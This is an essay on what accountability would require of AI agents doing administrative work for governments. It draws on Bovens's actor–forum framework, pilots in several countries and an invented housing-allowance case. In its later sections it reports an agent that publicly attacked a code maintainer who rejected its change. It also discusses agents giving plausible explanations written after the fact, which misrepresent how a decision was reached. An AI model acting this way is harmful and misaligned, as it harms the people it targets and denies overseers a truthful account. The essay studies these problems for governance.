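# What answerability would require of AI agents in government administration

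## What AI agents do in government offices

An AI agent is an AI model that uses the tools and permissions it is given to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Governments have begun to use agents for routine administrative work such as checking applications and issuing certificates, and some plan to let them decide cases. An agent that lowers a payment, opens a debt or refuses a claim takes an administrative action, because it changes a person's position in the name of the public body that uses it (the agency). Public bodies are supposed to be accountable for such actions, which means, roughly, that someone must explain them to a person or institution that can question and judge the explanation. That expectation developed around human officials, and it is much less clear how an agency could meet it when software chose the steps. The answer depends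 a good deal on how agents work and what governments let them do.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can draft a letter but cannot post it or look up anyone's income. For such tasks, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are small programs, each with a name and a description. One tool might query an income register, and another might change a payment. The developer also writes standing instructions that state the goal and the rules to follow. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on whose records, much as an office network stops a clerk from opening another department's files.

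The software then starts a loop by sending the model its instructions and a task. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch one person's income for March. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which takes the result into account in its next response. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches its step limit. Nobody writes out the sequence of steps in advance, so cases that look alike can go through different steps. An early misreading also becomes part of the input to every later step.

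Organisations use the term "agentic AI" for very different systems. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies it to systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. Germany's digital ministry, by contrast, ran a programme for "agentic AI" that included tools for writing up the minutes of meetings. A system's tools and permissions are therefore a better guide to what it may do than the term used in a press release.

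### Rules, scores, chatbots and agents

Governments automated decisions long before agents existed, and much of the writing on the subject conflates different technologies. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 91 influential papers. They found that 31% opened with one kind of system and then studied another, while 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they had studied could support. To address this, they propose a typology of five classes that separates two systems only where the technical difference matters for a public value such as accountability, or for a citizen's ability to contest a decision.

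| Class | Where its logic comes from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-coded | Programmers write the rules | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefit eligibility |
| Glass-box | The system learns rules from data, and experts can inspect them | A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect |
| Black-box | The system learns from data for one task, and even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the result | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants |
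| General-purpose | A developer, often an outside company, trains a model broadly, and users adapt it to many tasks | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model uses tools and acts in a loop | Estonia's Bürokratt, as an "early vision" |

For a housing allowance that depends on income, an AI agent with the right permissions can fetch a tenant's income, work out the new amount, change the payment and write to the tenant. Coded rules, risk scores and chatbots do not do all this by themselves. A coded eligibility rule takes an income figure and computes the amount in the same way for everyone. A risk score ranks recipients by how likely they are to have been overpaid, and an official then looks into the cases near the top. A chatbot explains the income rules to people who ask, but it may get them wrong. The MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told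 employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Of the later classes, general-purpose systems are a kind of black box, and agents are usually general-purpose models with extra software around them. An agency that adopts an agent is therefore giving the ability to act to a model whose workings experts cannot interpret, often one trained by an outside company. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to shift from checking outputs afterwards towards watching and interrupting the process while it runs.

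Hand-coded systems can contain thousands of intersecting rules, too complex for anyone to follow, and even a simple rule can discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which could exclude women on maternity leave. Real systems also mix the typology's classes. An agent can use a coded calculator for the arithmetic and the model only to read documents, which removes the model's arithmetic errors but not its reading errors.

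### Where discretion went

Housing laws can't cover every household's situation in advance, so they leave officials some room to choose whether a rule applies and how to read its terms. This room is called administrative discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed this discretion in two Dutch policy fields. It starts from Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal with citizens directly and whose many small choices add up to the policy people experience. In the old Dutch student grants department, these choices could be very personal. Officials gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could afford an education.

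The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant but only pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, with a person assessing the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students began to enter their own data, staff typing began to disappear, and the organisation moved towards what they call a system-level bureaucracy, where employees build and connect information systems and do not handle individual cases.

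Dutch traffic enforcement changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the licence plate and a computer issued a fixed fine, whether or not a sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system designers, who must choose definitions and settle vague terms to write any software at all. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses that nobody had voted on, and an administrative court rejected it.

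*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites studies in which front-line staff kept some freedom because they controlled what went into the computer. It also describes how heavily agencies had come to depend on each other's data. In 2014 a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and the income figure from each decision went into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. A wrong figure, or a correct one that someone misreads, can therefore affect decisions at other agencies.

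A designer who codes "regular monthly income" into conventional software has to choose a definition, which then applies identically to everyone and can be found by an auditor. A designer who writes instructions for an AI agent can use the phrase without defining it and leave the model to apply it case by case. Street-level officials used to make that kind of choice, but now neither an official nor the designer makes it. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agents may diffuse discretionary power away from human decision-makers. The housing allowance example suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it.

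Agents may also handle more kinds of decisions than older software did. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation mainly where the law has an if/then form, because such rules are easy to code, and much less where it lists interests for an official to weigh. A language model can take instructions of either kind, though it may not weigh the interests well.

### Deployed, piloted and announced

Nearly all governments of richer countries now use some form of AI. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) counts at least one use in 35 of 36 member states. Agents that take administrative actions are far rarer, and governments currently let software do less on its own than their announcements suggest.

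The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI. On 18 May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and the training of 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports that the minister in charge repeated the target at a staff workshop in June.

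In August more than 100 officials met to launch the strategic planning under the principle "human leads, AI enables", a phrase from Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). The principle is compatible with almost any division of labour. Neither cabinet statement specifies which actions a person must approve, and accountability would depend on that detail. An agency under pressure to move fast has little reason to be cautious in deciding which actions need approval.

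Ukraine's state portal, Diia, opened an agent called Diia.AI on 1 September 2025. At first it only issued income certificates, as Kyrychenko (2025) reported in *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*. In May 2026 the agent reached the mobile app, where it issues residency certificates and sends people a payment link when they receive a traffic fine. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes it as an open beta test that runs on Google's Gemini model. Residents receive a document within minutes of asking for it, and the ministry mentions no official who approves it. The stakes are modest because a certificate restates what the state already has on record and residents still pay their fines themselves.

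Estonia's Bürokratt does less than its place in the typology might suggest. It currently helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative when it gets stuck, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from its developer, the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA). OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) reports that it was in use in 22 public-sector service environments by March 2026. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe an upgrade that will let a language model query state databases, with the long-term aim of co-ordinating the agents of different public bodies. RIA has a separate project, Aruait, to prepare the rules and technology for future autonomous assistants. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes a plan, backed by the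 prime minister in June, to give agents digital identities so that they could act for people and organisations within limits that others can verify and audit.

The German pilots offer the best evidence of how agents perform on real casework. Between March and May 2026, the federal digital ministry (BMDS) tested products from nine start-ups in 19 municipalities. According to OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), the agents checked applications for completeness, requested missing documents and prepared proposals for officials. The BMDS results report, *Deutschland kann KI*, sorts the products into three levels of autonomy. Products at the lowest level turn recordings into minutes. Those at the middle level plan their own steps within set limits, and those at the highest read and write data by themselves and change their approach when something fails. The ministry let no agent at any level decide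 a case or generate a decision letter, and an official checked and released the result.

Results from the pilots give some support to that caution. In the district of Borken, one of the highest-level systems processed applications for help with care costs, at about one dollar for a 75-page file. It reached 76.7% accuracy in separating and classifying the documents and 60% in the harder task of checking the applicant's assets, against a target above 90%. Total processing time still fell by 20%. In two other pilots, 18 people in the town of Nettetal completed a digital application for housing benefit, with a mandatory check by a second person, and Frankfurt and Düsseldorf tested income checks for subsidised housing on synthetic data. These were small three-month trials, and systems of this kind improve quickly, so the error rates may soon be out of date, but the ministry's rule about who decides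 does not depend on them.

American states are also turning to AI to help manage benefits, under pressure from stricter rules. From 2027, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food, will require more frequent eligibility checks. Florida's lawmakers have put money in the 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and some other states use AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) warns that people can lose benefits for which they qualify because of a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two applications.

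The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published on 25 September 2026, introduces a new working group of officials from several governments. The group sits under the OECD's committee of senior digital government officials and will work out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. Its members come from different legal traditions and do not expect agents to develop identically in each country, but they agree that the technology is advancing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

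### Ms K.'s housing allowance

The following case is invented. Ms K. receives a housing allowance of €620 a month. The allowance falls by 40 cents for each euro of regular monthly income above €1,425, and one-off payments do not count. Her regular income is exactly €1,425, so she is entitled to the full amount. Then her employer pays her €525 in back pay, once. The agency has given an AI agent permission to read the income register, change payments, open debts and send letters without an official's approval. The agent takes these steps:

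1. It retrieves Ms K.'s income from the register, which shows €1,950.
2. It treats the whole sum as regular monthly income and misses that €525 of it is one-off back pay.
3. It calculates the reduction: €1,950 is €525 above the threshold, and 40% of €525 is €210.
4. It cuts the monthly allowance from €620 to €410.
5. It applies the same cut to the past three months, which makes €630.
6. It opens a debt of €630 in Ms K.'s name.
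7. It sends her a letter with the decision.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, but in step 2 it puts a payment into the wrong legal category, and everything afterwards follows from that mistake. Steps 1 to 3 do not change Ms K.'s position. From step 4 onwards, the agent takes administrative actions that leave her with €210 a month less for rent and a debt she does not owe. Under the rule in the German pilots, an official would have had to check the result before any of these actions took effect, but might not have noticed the back pay.

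A hand-coded system could make the same mistake if its programmers had never provided for back pay. But that system would repeat the error for every recipient with back pay, and a programmer could find the fault in the code. The agent may have classified a hundred back payments correctly before it misclassified Ms K.'s.

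## Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Ms K. will want someone to explain the €630 debt to her and then withdraw it. Most governments would accept that their agencies are accountable for mistakes like this one, but the word often commits them to very little. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) cites a survey of bills proposed to the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, and most of them hardly used the word again.

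Mark Bovens distinguishes two meanings of accountability. People often call an organisation accountable to praise it as open, fair and willing to listen. Whether an agency deserves this praise is hard to test, since the standards vary with the role, the period and the speaker's politics. In the second meaning, accountability is a relation in which one party can call another to account. Whether such a relation exists is a question of fact, and it may be absent even when an agency behaves well.

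### The seven conditions

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines this second meaning. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. He breaks the definition down into seven conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is an actor and a forum. Either can be a person or an organisation, so the agency can be the actor and a court, a minister or a journalist its forum. A statement addressed to nobody in particular does not count.
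2. The actor has an obligation. A law may impose it, or it may be informal, like the pressure on a minister to hold a press conference. An agency that can choose whether to answer at all is not accountable.
3. The actor must explain and justify. It has to tell the forum what happened and give reasons why that was right. A leaflet on how housing allowances work does neither.
4. The account concerns the actor's own conduct, such as its spending or its fairness. The agency cannot just point out that Ms K.'s employer reported the payment.
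5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement, which may be favourable.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Suppose Ms K. appeals. The agency gives the appeals body the income from the register, the threshold and the rate of reduction. The figures and the arithmetic are correct. The back pay comes up only when a member asks what the income consisted of. If the process had ended after the first stage, the agency's account would have been accurate even though its decision was wrong.

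Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, but it can also improve later conduct, because officials who expect to be questioned often adjust their decisions in advance.

### Forums and the problem of many eyes

Bovens lists five types of forum that a public body may face. Each would be interested in a different aspect of Ms K.'s case.

| Type | Examples | A question it might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
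| Political | Parliament, voters, the media | Why did the minister let an agent open debts without an official's approval? |
| Legal | Courts | Does the law allow the agency to count back pay as regular income? |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen | How many other recipients have wrong debts? |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Did the engineers test the agent as their profession requires? |
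| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients | Do tenants with irregular pay suffer most? |

These forums differ in power. A court can compel the agency to answer, while a tenants' association usually depends on the agency's goodwill. Bovens doubts that citizen panels and similar arrangements amount to full accountability, because they often cannot judge or sanction anyone. Auditors and ombudsmen have few powers of their own over an agency, but agencies know that most report to a minister or parliament.

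An agency that answers to several forums has what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they may disagree about the same conduct. Parliament might praise the agency for recovering overpayments quickly while a court condemns how it did so. An account written for one forum may also be useless to another. An auditor can work with error rates across 10,000 cases, but Ms K. can learn nothing from them about her own case.

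### Actors and the problem of many hands

Forums have the reverse difficulty, because many people contribute to what an organisation does and outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what. Some leave before their decisions take effect, and their successors follow practices whose origin they do not know. Bovens describes the result as "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In Ms K.'s case, the many hands include the developer who left "regular monthly income" undefined in the agent's instructions, the manager who gave the agent permission to open debts and the vendor that supplied the model.

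Forums deal with this problem in four ways:

- Under corporate accountability, the forum treats the organisation as a single actor. A court can order the agency to cancel the debt without finding out whose fault it was.
- Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything and then questions subordinates, who question theirs. Ministers answer to parliament in this way.
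- Under collective accountability, any member may have to answer for the whole organisation. Bovens thinks this is appropriate only in special cases, such as a small cabinet whose members decide together.
- Under individual accountability, each person answers for their own contribution, like a doctor before a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens considers this the fairest basis for blame, but it requires the forum to know who did what.

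Corporate accountability would be enough to get Ms K. her money back. It might not prevent the next wrong debt, because that requires someone to find the faulty instruction and have the authority to change it.

Agents could make this search harder. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) point out in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that one agent may use tools and databases from several departments, each with its own managers. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how their organisations oversee digital projects. Separate data protection and security units approved projects at particular moments, such as when a project began to process a new kind of data, and generally did not oversee them in between. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but where it is the practice, several units will have approved an agent without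 any of them monitoring it between approvals.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects the idea that AI inevitably makes responsibility disappear. It attributes "ethics sinks", the places where responsibility does disappear, to design decisions that an organisation could make differently. That seems right for much of Ms K.'s case. The agency could have named an official to answer for each of the agent's permissions before putting the agent into use. The official would need authority across departments, though, and the interviews suggest that few officials have it.

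### Three standards for judging the arrangement

For Bovens, whether an accountability relation exists is a yes-or-no question, but whether it works well enough is a matter of degree, judged by its purpose. From a democratic perspective, accountability should help voters and their representatives monitor the executive and change its behaviour. From a constitutional perspective, it should curb the abuse of power, which requires forums with enough authority to uncover and deter wrongdoing. From a learning perspective, it should lead public bodies to notice their mistakes and improve.

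An arrangement can do well by one standard and badly by another. Heavy penalties for every wrong debt might deter an agency from careless automation but would also give its staff a reason to keep quiet about errors that colleagues could learn from. Bovens also describes an "accountability trap", in which administrators get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work. An agency could fall into it by improving the wording of its agent's letters until reviewers stop complaining, while the agent keeps misreading back pay.

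### What does not count as accountability

Transparency is the most common substitute for accountability. If the agency published its agent's source code and instructions on a website, but nobody had the task of examining them, Bovens would not call this accountability, because the agency would not have to explain itself to any particular forum. A journalist might read the files, find a flaw and get a question asked in parliament. The minister would then have to account for the flaw. The files would have helped, but the accountability relation would be between the minister and parliament. With an AI agent, the files might not contain the flaw, since the model decides case by case what "regular" means.

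A help line comes closer. Suppose Ms K. calls the agency and an employee goes through the calculation with her, but has no power to reopen the case or pass on an objection. She can ask questions and get answers, so there is some answerability. But nothing happens if she finds the answers unconvincing, so the sixth and seventh conditions fail. The help line would lead to a forum if its staff had to forward her objection to someone with a duty to decide on it.

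Responsiveness means considering what people need and want. An agency that consults tenants before it introduces an AI agent is responsive, and may end up with a better agent. But consultation comes before the agency acts, and does not oblige it to justify anything afterwards.

Control is broader than accountability because it includes any means of directing behaviour, such as orders, budgets and laws. An engineer who withdraws an agent's permission to open debts controls the agent effectively without anyone having to explain its conduct. Many technical safeguards for AI agents are of this kind. They can prevent harm, but they do not provide Ms K. with an explanation of harm that has already happened.

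Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or accept a penalty. It often follows from a court judgement, but it can also exist without anyone giving an account. If a law granted an automatic payment of €100 for every wrong debt, Ms K. would get the money but still not know what went wrong. Someone can also be held to account without being liable, as when a minister who has broken no law resigns over a failed computer system.

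### Are sanctions part of the definition?

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and in many countries can criticise but not punish them. If Ms K.'s ombudsman questions the agency and finds that it treated her wrongly, the first six conditions hold. Scholars disagree about whether the seventh is necessary. Some consider it enough that an actor reports, justifies itself and debates with the forum. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor only provides information and risks nothing if the forum is dissatisfied.

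He nevertheless avoids the word "sanctions" in his definition. It sounds legal, so it would exclude ombudsmen, who can be very effective in obtaining redress. It also suggests that forums exist to find fault, although many of their judgements are favourable and some lead to rewards. His term, "consequences", covers fines, dismissals and bad publicity, as well as a forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forum need not bring these about itself. For example, an ombudsman's report may lead parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

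Bovens counts merely having to give an account in front of television cameras as a possible consequence. If that is enough, the seventh condition excludes very little, because having to answer in public is then a consequence of having to answer. By contrast, *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, quotes Kaler, for whom the power to punish alone has, if anything, a better claim to be called accountability than giving information does.

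For people in Ms K.'s position, the most important consequence is usually that someone corrects the decision. A forum that could only punish the agency, for example with a fine, would not get her back the €210 a month. One that could have the debt cancelled would do more for her, even if it could punish nobody.

### How the framework reached algorithms

Busuioc (2020) applies Bovens's definition to public bodies that use AI in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*. She divides the process into information, explanation and consequences, and finds that a failure in one phase carries over into the next. Forums lack information because the systems are complex and companies keep their workings secret. Without that information, officials cannot properly explain a result, and people who cannot get an explanation have difficulty challenging the decision. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that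 American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison, although neither the court nor the defendant knew how the program had produced the score. The state's supreme court found no violation of the defendant's rights.

Busuioc limits her analysis to AI that informs a human decision, because that was how public bodies mostly used it in 2020. The actors in her account are all human. Managers have a duty to buy tools that allow the administration to give reasons, and the officials who use the tools are responsible for the outcome. A forum therefore has to examine both how the software produced its output and how the official used it. She is sceptical about the official's role, because people tend to defer to automated advice and an official who does not understand a system is a "hollow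 check" on it.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp 2021) treats the problem as one of delegation, which can go wrong even with simple software. It describes a public employee who ranks job applicants with a program that is unsuitable for the post. Her managers have encouraged her to use it, and she has had too little training to know its limits. When someone asks for her reasons, she answers truthfully that the program seemed the fairest method in the time she had. Her answer is worth little because she does not understand what she delegated. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable person should accept it, and that blaming her would not produce accountability either.

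Loi and Spielkamp distinguish two ways to make a public body accountable for its software. In direct public accountability, the body informs the public, which judges for itself. In indirect public accountability, auditors examine the body on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp require that auditors have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, that the auditors or another body, such as a court, can impose sanctions, and that the auditors are themselves accountable. They found little awareness of these differences in 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector. The guidelines often included requirements for testing and documentation under the heading of accountability, without giving any outsider a right to see the results.

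The indirect route suits systems that most citizens lack the time and skill to examine. It is weaker on individual cases. An audit of a sample may not include Ms K.'s file, so she would still need a way to raise her own case.

Accountability matters even if software makes better decisions than officials do. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder principles than the government and builds them into the software she sells to it. Citizens are better off, but someone they never elected and cannot question now governs part of their lives. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign technocracy. This argument will not persuade people who value democracy only for its results, but they have a more practical reason to want accountability, since without it nobody can be sure the results are as good as the company believes.

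Novelli and colleagues identify accountability with answerability and name three conditions that make it possible. The two sides must recognise each other's authority, the actor must be open to questioning from outside, and the arrangement must limit the actor's power. They also list seven features that anyone designing such an arrangement has to specify. For Ms K., these could be:

- the context (housing benefits)
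- the range of tasks to account for (the agent's instructions, its permissions and the decision itself)
- the actor (the agency)
- the forum (an appeals body)
- the standard (the statutory meaning of regular income)
- the process (an appeal)
- the implications (a corrected payment)

The range of actors is the most useful addition to Bovens's account for this purpose because it separates the people who design and develop a system from those who put it to use.

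The standard by which a forum judges an actor is easy to overlook. Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability can verify whether someone has complied with a norm but cannot supply the norm. If the law never settled whether back pay is regular income, an appeals body could question the agency but would have no standard for judging its answers.

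### When the system acts by itself

According to Lechterman, accountability gaps arise either because the parties disagree about who owes an account to whom, or because they agree but the actor cannot give one. Bovens's definition addresses the first problem fairly well because it allows an organisation to be an actor. The agency can therefore answer for Ms K.'s debt whether or not an AI agent could ever count as an actor. The second problem is more serious, because much of the framework assumes that a person handled the case.

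Busuioc describes an official who receives advice from a system and remains responsible for the decision. No official had that role in Ms K.'s case, because nobody at the agency read her file between the time her income was retrieved and the time the letter was sent. The employee who ranked job applicants had reasons, however poor, but no official ever had a reason for counting Ms K.'s back pay as regular income. Someone will therefore have to work out afterwards any explanation of that step that the agency gives the appeals body.

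The expectation of being questioned also has less effect when an agent handles the case. A caseworker who knows that an appeals body may read the file has a personal reason to check an odd payment. An agent has no career or reputation at stake, so only the people who configure and supervise it feel this pressure, and they may be unable to follow what it does. Schmitz and colleagues warn that agents produce so many events that separate oversight units could not keep up, and conclude that the departments using the agents must do much of the supervision themselves.

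Loi and Spielkamp assume that some person always controls automation and is responsible for it. This holds for the decision to delegate work to an AI agent, because a manager chose the agent's permissions and a forum can ask why. It does not hold in the same way for the agent's individual decisions. Asked about one of these, the manager could truthfully reply that the agent made fewer mistakes in testing than the caseworkers it replaced. That may be a good reason to use the agent, but it does not explain why Ms K. should repay €630.

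## Whether an AI agent can be the one that answers

If the manager cannot explain why Ms K. should repay €630, the obvious next step is to ask the AI agent. It handled the file, and it will produce a paragraph of reasons for anyone who asks. Whether that paragraph counts as an answer depends on what people mean by "holding the system accountable". They could mean any of three things:

- The agent is the actor. It owes Ms K. an explanation, and it faces the consequences.
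- The agent supplies the account. It provides records and explanations, but the agency, or an official acting for it, answers to Ms K. and faces the consequences.
- The whole arrangement is the actor. The agency, its staff, the agent and its records produced the debt together, and they answer for it as one unit.

People can use the phrase "accountable agent" without noticing that they disagree widely about what it means. A vendor that sells one may only be promising good logs, while a minister who repeats the phrase in parliament may seem to say that the software will take the blame.

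### The seven conditions applied to the agent

An AI agent is neither a person nor an organisation, but Bovens's seven conditions help to show what it would lack as an actor.

| Condition | The agent in Ms K.'s case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor and forum | Ms K. can write to it, but its model, instructions and memory may all have changed since the decision | Imitates |
| Obligation | It responds because the agency told it to, and the agency can delete that instruction | Fails |
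| Explanation and justification | It can generate reasons for counting the back pay, but these may have played no part in the misreading | Imitates |
| Own conduct | It classified the payment and opened the debt, but people chose its permissions and left "regular monthly income" undefined | Meets in part |
| Questions | An appeals body can question it for as long as it likes | Meets |
| Judgement | The appeals body can find that it misclassified the payment | Meets |
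| Consequences | The agency can retrain it or shut it down, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose | Fails |

The two conditions that the agent clearly meets depend almost entirely on the forum. An appeals body could also examine a spreadsheet and judge one of its formulas wrong, but nobody would call the spreadsheet accountable.

The result for obligation holds even though a caseworker also answers questions on an employer's instructions, because the caseworker's duty remains if the employer changes its mind. A court can summon a caseworker who left the agency years ago and require a truthful answer. The agent's "duty" lasts only as long as the agency wants it to, so it is useless for holding the agency to account.

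In practice, an AI agent may do more harm where it imitates answerability than where it plainly fails at it. Ms K. can easily see that nobody will punish a computer program, but she is less likely to notice that a courteous explanation is new text, written after the event by a model that may have changed since it handled her file.

### The argument that only humans can answer

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson conclude that humans must carry all responsibility for what a public body does. Their argument has three main premises:

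1. Accountability works through reward and punishment, so anyone who is to be accountable must respond to penalties.
2. Nobody can rely on an AI system to respond to penalties.
3. Responsibility disappears when an institution treats an AI system as responsible anyway, and the institution could have chosen a different design.

The first premise comes from an account of how bureaucracies control their staff. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little blame, provided they follow the rules. The bargain holds because officials care about promotion, pay and staying out of prison. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy needs its members to respond to penalties, whatever makes them respond, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

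One objection is that organisations feel nothing either, yet courts often fine them. But a fine affects the people who run the organisation. Schmitz and Bryson themselves allow at one point that legal entities may hold the responsibility. Another objection comes from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible. People could monitor, modify, disconnect or delete it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these measures are ordinary cybersecurity, and are no more a form of accountability than swatting a fly is.

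This disagreement is partly about wording, since both sides would switch off a faulty agent. But the wording matters in practice, because a parliamentary committee that believes it has punished the culprit may not ask who gave the agent permission to open debts.

The premise also looks too strong for Ms K.'s case, because cancelling a debt requires no punishment. But an appeals body has to address its order to somebody who will carry it out even when it is unwelcome. It helps if the threat of a penalty has some influence on them, if only in the background.

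For the second premise, Schmitz and Bryson point out that human aversions to losing status or liberty are permanent and hard to remove. Developers can easily build an AI system that responds to incentives, but an operator or attacker can just as easily stop it from responding or delete its memory of the penalty. An agency that runs its own agent would therefore control whether any penalty against the agent had an effect.

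Someone could object that developers already train models with a kind of penalty, by lowering the chance of outputs that people rate badly. This changes behaviour, but the developers decide what to penalise and when to stop. A harder objection is that a future system might have motives nobody can alter. Schmitz and Bryson would still keep such a system out of government, because a bureaucracy relies on staff with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question a bad instruction. Their argument here is about what governments should want rather than what AI can do. It gives a good reason not to fill an agency with copies of one system, but it does not show that such a system could not answer for its conduct.

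*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges the conclusion on different grounds, arguing that an AI system can be blameworthy in the sense that bad conduct is attributable to it. Even if this is right, it helps Ms K. very little. She could truthfully say that the agent was at fault, but nobody would owe her an explanation as a result.

The third premise concerns ethics sinks, which Schmitz and Bryson define more exactly as gaps in responsibility that people overlook because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. Software that talks like a person makes this mistake more likely. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an extreme case from outside government. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, offered a code change to the maintainers of a widely used programming library. When they rejected it, the agent published a personal attack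 on one of them. Its accounts passed for a human's, and OpenClaw's default template included the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For over a week, nobody could identify the person who ran the agent. The maintainer it attacked estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

The claim that such outcomes are a matter of design is compatible with the work of Nguyen and colleagues, who list 20 conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort". They based the list on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of the conditions in the OpenClaw case. They mean that no effort succeeds while the arrangement stays as it is, and changing the arrangement is a design decision.

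They differ more in how much they expect of institutions. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which organisations benefit from having nobody to blame, and so would have little interest in a better design. They also describe "nominal responsibility", where the person responsible on paper has no authority to intervene. An agency could appoint such a person to satisfy a rule that a human must answer. Schmitz and Bryson try to prevent this by requiring that the responsible person have real discretion and something to lose.

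They also require that officials be able to verify that a system works correctly, and consider this feasible as long as people can read both the law and the results. An official could have checked Ms K.'s case in a minute by looking at her payslip. But checking every case this way would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so an agency may well skip checks that it could carry out.

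### Responsibility gaps and strict answerability

Schmitz and Bryson assume that there is always some human to whom an institution could fairly assign responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is no longer true of machines that learn. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his argument that the machine cannot be blamed because humans programmed it, and the programmers cannot be blamed because they could not foresee what it would learn to do. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. The developer of the housing agent, for example, could say that it had handled a hundred back payments correctly and that nobody could have predicted the mistake that followed.

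How serious a responsibility gap is depends on the kind of responsibility missing. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a distinction between gaps in culpability, which concern blame and legal liability, and gaps in moral or public accountability, which concern the ability to trace and explain what happened. Matthias's argument is strongest on culpability. Ms K. could accept that nobody was to blame, provided the agency explained the error and corrected it.

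Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt that lack of knowledge and control is the real problem. They call these two conditions a "red herring", because research in cognitive science suggests that people also have limited insight into, and control over, their own behaviour. People still hold each other responsible. This weakens the idea that AI is unique, though an official who misread a payslip could at least look at it again and say what went wrong.

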